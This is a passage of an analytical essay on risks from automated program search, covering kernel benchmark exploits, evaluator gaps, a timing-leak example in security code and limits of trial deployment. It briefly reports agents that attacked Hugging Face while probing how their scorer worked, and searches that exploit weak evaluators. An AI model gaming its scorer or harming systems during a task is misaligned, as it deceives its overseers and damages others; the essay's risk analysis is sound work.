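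One reason no incidents are known may be that they are hard to notice. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that faults in kernel libraries can corrupt a model's outputs without any visible error, and that current tests often miss problems with low-precision numbers. If a kernel made a model slightly worse, its owner might blame the training data or never notice. Companies that found such a fault would also have little reason to publish it.

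The recorded consequences are mostly withdrawn claims, like Sakana's, and wasted effort. Agarwal and colleagues found ten measurement errors during 19 experiments, and each had led them to a confident but wrong conclusion. One error made it look as if every kernel had cheated, when the software hadn't tested any. In another, the candidate and the reference started from different random weights because the code hadn't set the random seed. Two of the errors hid real results, and after fixing them the researchers found three genuine speedups. They exposed four of the ten errors by running a hand-written kernel that they knew to be correct through the whole process, a precaution that takes little effort.

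### Could a search without goals produce something dangerous?

A search algorithm has no plans for the world after it stops, but this doesn't guarantee that its product is safe. The argument for worrying has four steps:

1. The search tries a huge number of programs and keeps the ones that score best.
2. The evaluator leaves out something that matters.
3. People treat the high score as a sufficient reason to use the winner.
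4. They use it where a mistake is very costly or can't be undone.

John Wentworth makes a related argument in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. He imagines someone asking a language model to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The design works, and the user shares it online, but the generator is also easy to turn into a bomb. The model would have disclosed this if asked, but nobody asked. Wentworth concludes that a tool isn't safe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions about things too complicated for them to understand.

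The danger in Wentworth's story is an unlucky side effect of the design. Program search can be worse in this respect, because leaving out a safeguard often makes a program faster, and the search selects for the omission. Suppose a search tries to speed up a routine that compares a 16-byte security code with the correct one. A routine that stops at the first wrong byte gives the right answer for every input and is faster than one that always checks all 16. But its running time depends on how many bytes were right before the first mistake, so an attacker who can measure the time precisely can work out the code byte by byte, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts. Without the timing information, the attacker would have to guess among 256^16 possible codes.

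Neither more tests of the output nor a formal proof that covered only the output would reveal this flaw. Programmers have known about such timing leaks for decades, so an expert would probably catch this one. Gorantala and colleagues mention leaks of this general kind as a risk of AI-written encryption code, but none of the checks they list looks for them. Their code is a relatively safe place to start because it works on data that stays encrypted.

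The known cases support the first three steps. In *Contour*, simple hill climbing selected a kernel that skipped a necessary write to memory, so the first step doesn't require intent to cheat. The gap in the encryption evaluator is a recent example of the second step, and it occurred even though the team was trying hard to be thorough. InfoQ (2026) illustrates the third step in its report on AlphaEvolve's general release, which warns that customers have to measure every property they care about because the search will exploit whatever they leave out.

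Sakana's announcement is the clearest example of the third step. The usual tests also err heavily towards accepting too much. In the audit by Shah and Shrestha, the standard check accepted 1,487 kernels that their stricter verifier rejected, and rejected only 14 that the verifier accepted, although some of the 1,487 broke rules that many users wouldn't care about.

The fourth step has much less support. Discovered programs are used where errors would be expensive, as in Google's chips, but the chip designers didn't rely on the score. Sakana's unreliable kernels led to an embarrassing retraction rather than a failure in service. No known case combines blind trust in a score with a use where errors would be expensive. The possible damage also depends on what the program controls. A faulty kernel could spoil a long training run and a faulty encryption routine could expose private data, but neither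 would cause widespread physical destruction.

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that nothing is inherently safe, so an argument about risk has to show that the harm is likely or large enough to matter. Wentworth replied that if designers solve a safety problem, they take the risk once, but if they leave it to users, users take the risk again with every use. The commenter expected the risk to keep falling anyway, as accident rates have for centuries, because people learn from accidents and build better tools.

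Both are partly right about program search. Defences against known exploits are spreading, and a good evaluator can serve many searches. But each new kind of task needs a new evaluator, and now that AlphaEvolve is generally available, many of the people writing evaluators will be first-timers.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked. That case differs because those agents pursued an aim and did the damage themselves while running. In the argument above, the danger comes from a finished program that someone chooses to use after the search has ended.

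### Real use as a test

One reply to the argument is that using a program also tests it, often better than any benchmark does. Borg's ranking rule supports this. Google could measure the rule's effect on real machines, the result matched the simulator, and Google could presumably have gone back to the old rule easily. A company can also release a program to a few machines first to limit the damage if it fails.

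A trial deployment works well for catching frequent failures that people can see, but it can miss rare or less visible ones. Suppose a kernel returns a wrong number once in every 10 million runs. A trial of a million runs has only about a 10% chance of including an error. Meta's models rank advertisements hundreds of trillions of times a day, and a kernel that ran 100 trillion times a day would make 10 million errors daily. If each error only showed someone a slightly less suitable advertisement, nothing would crash and nobody would complain. To find the fault, Meta would have to compare a sample of the kernel's outputs with those of a trusted program.

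Some failures also appear too late to fix easily. An encryption routine with a timing leak works normally for its owner until an attacker exploits it, and the attacker has good reason to keep the leak secret. An arithmetic error in a finished chip remains as long as the chip is in use, whereas a ranking rule can be withdrawn in minutes.
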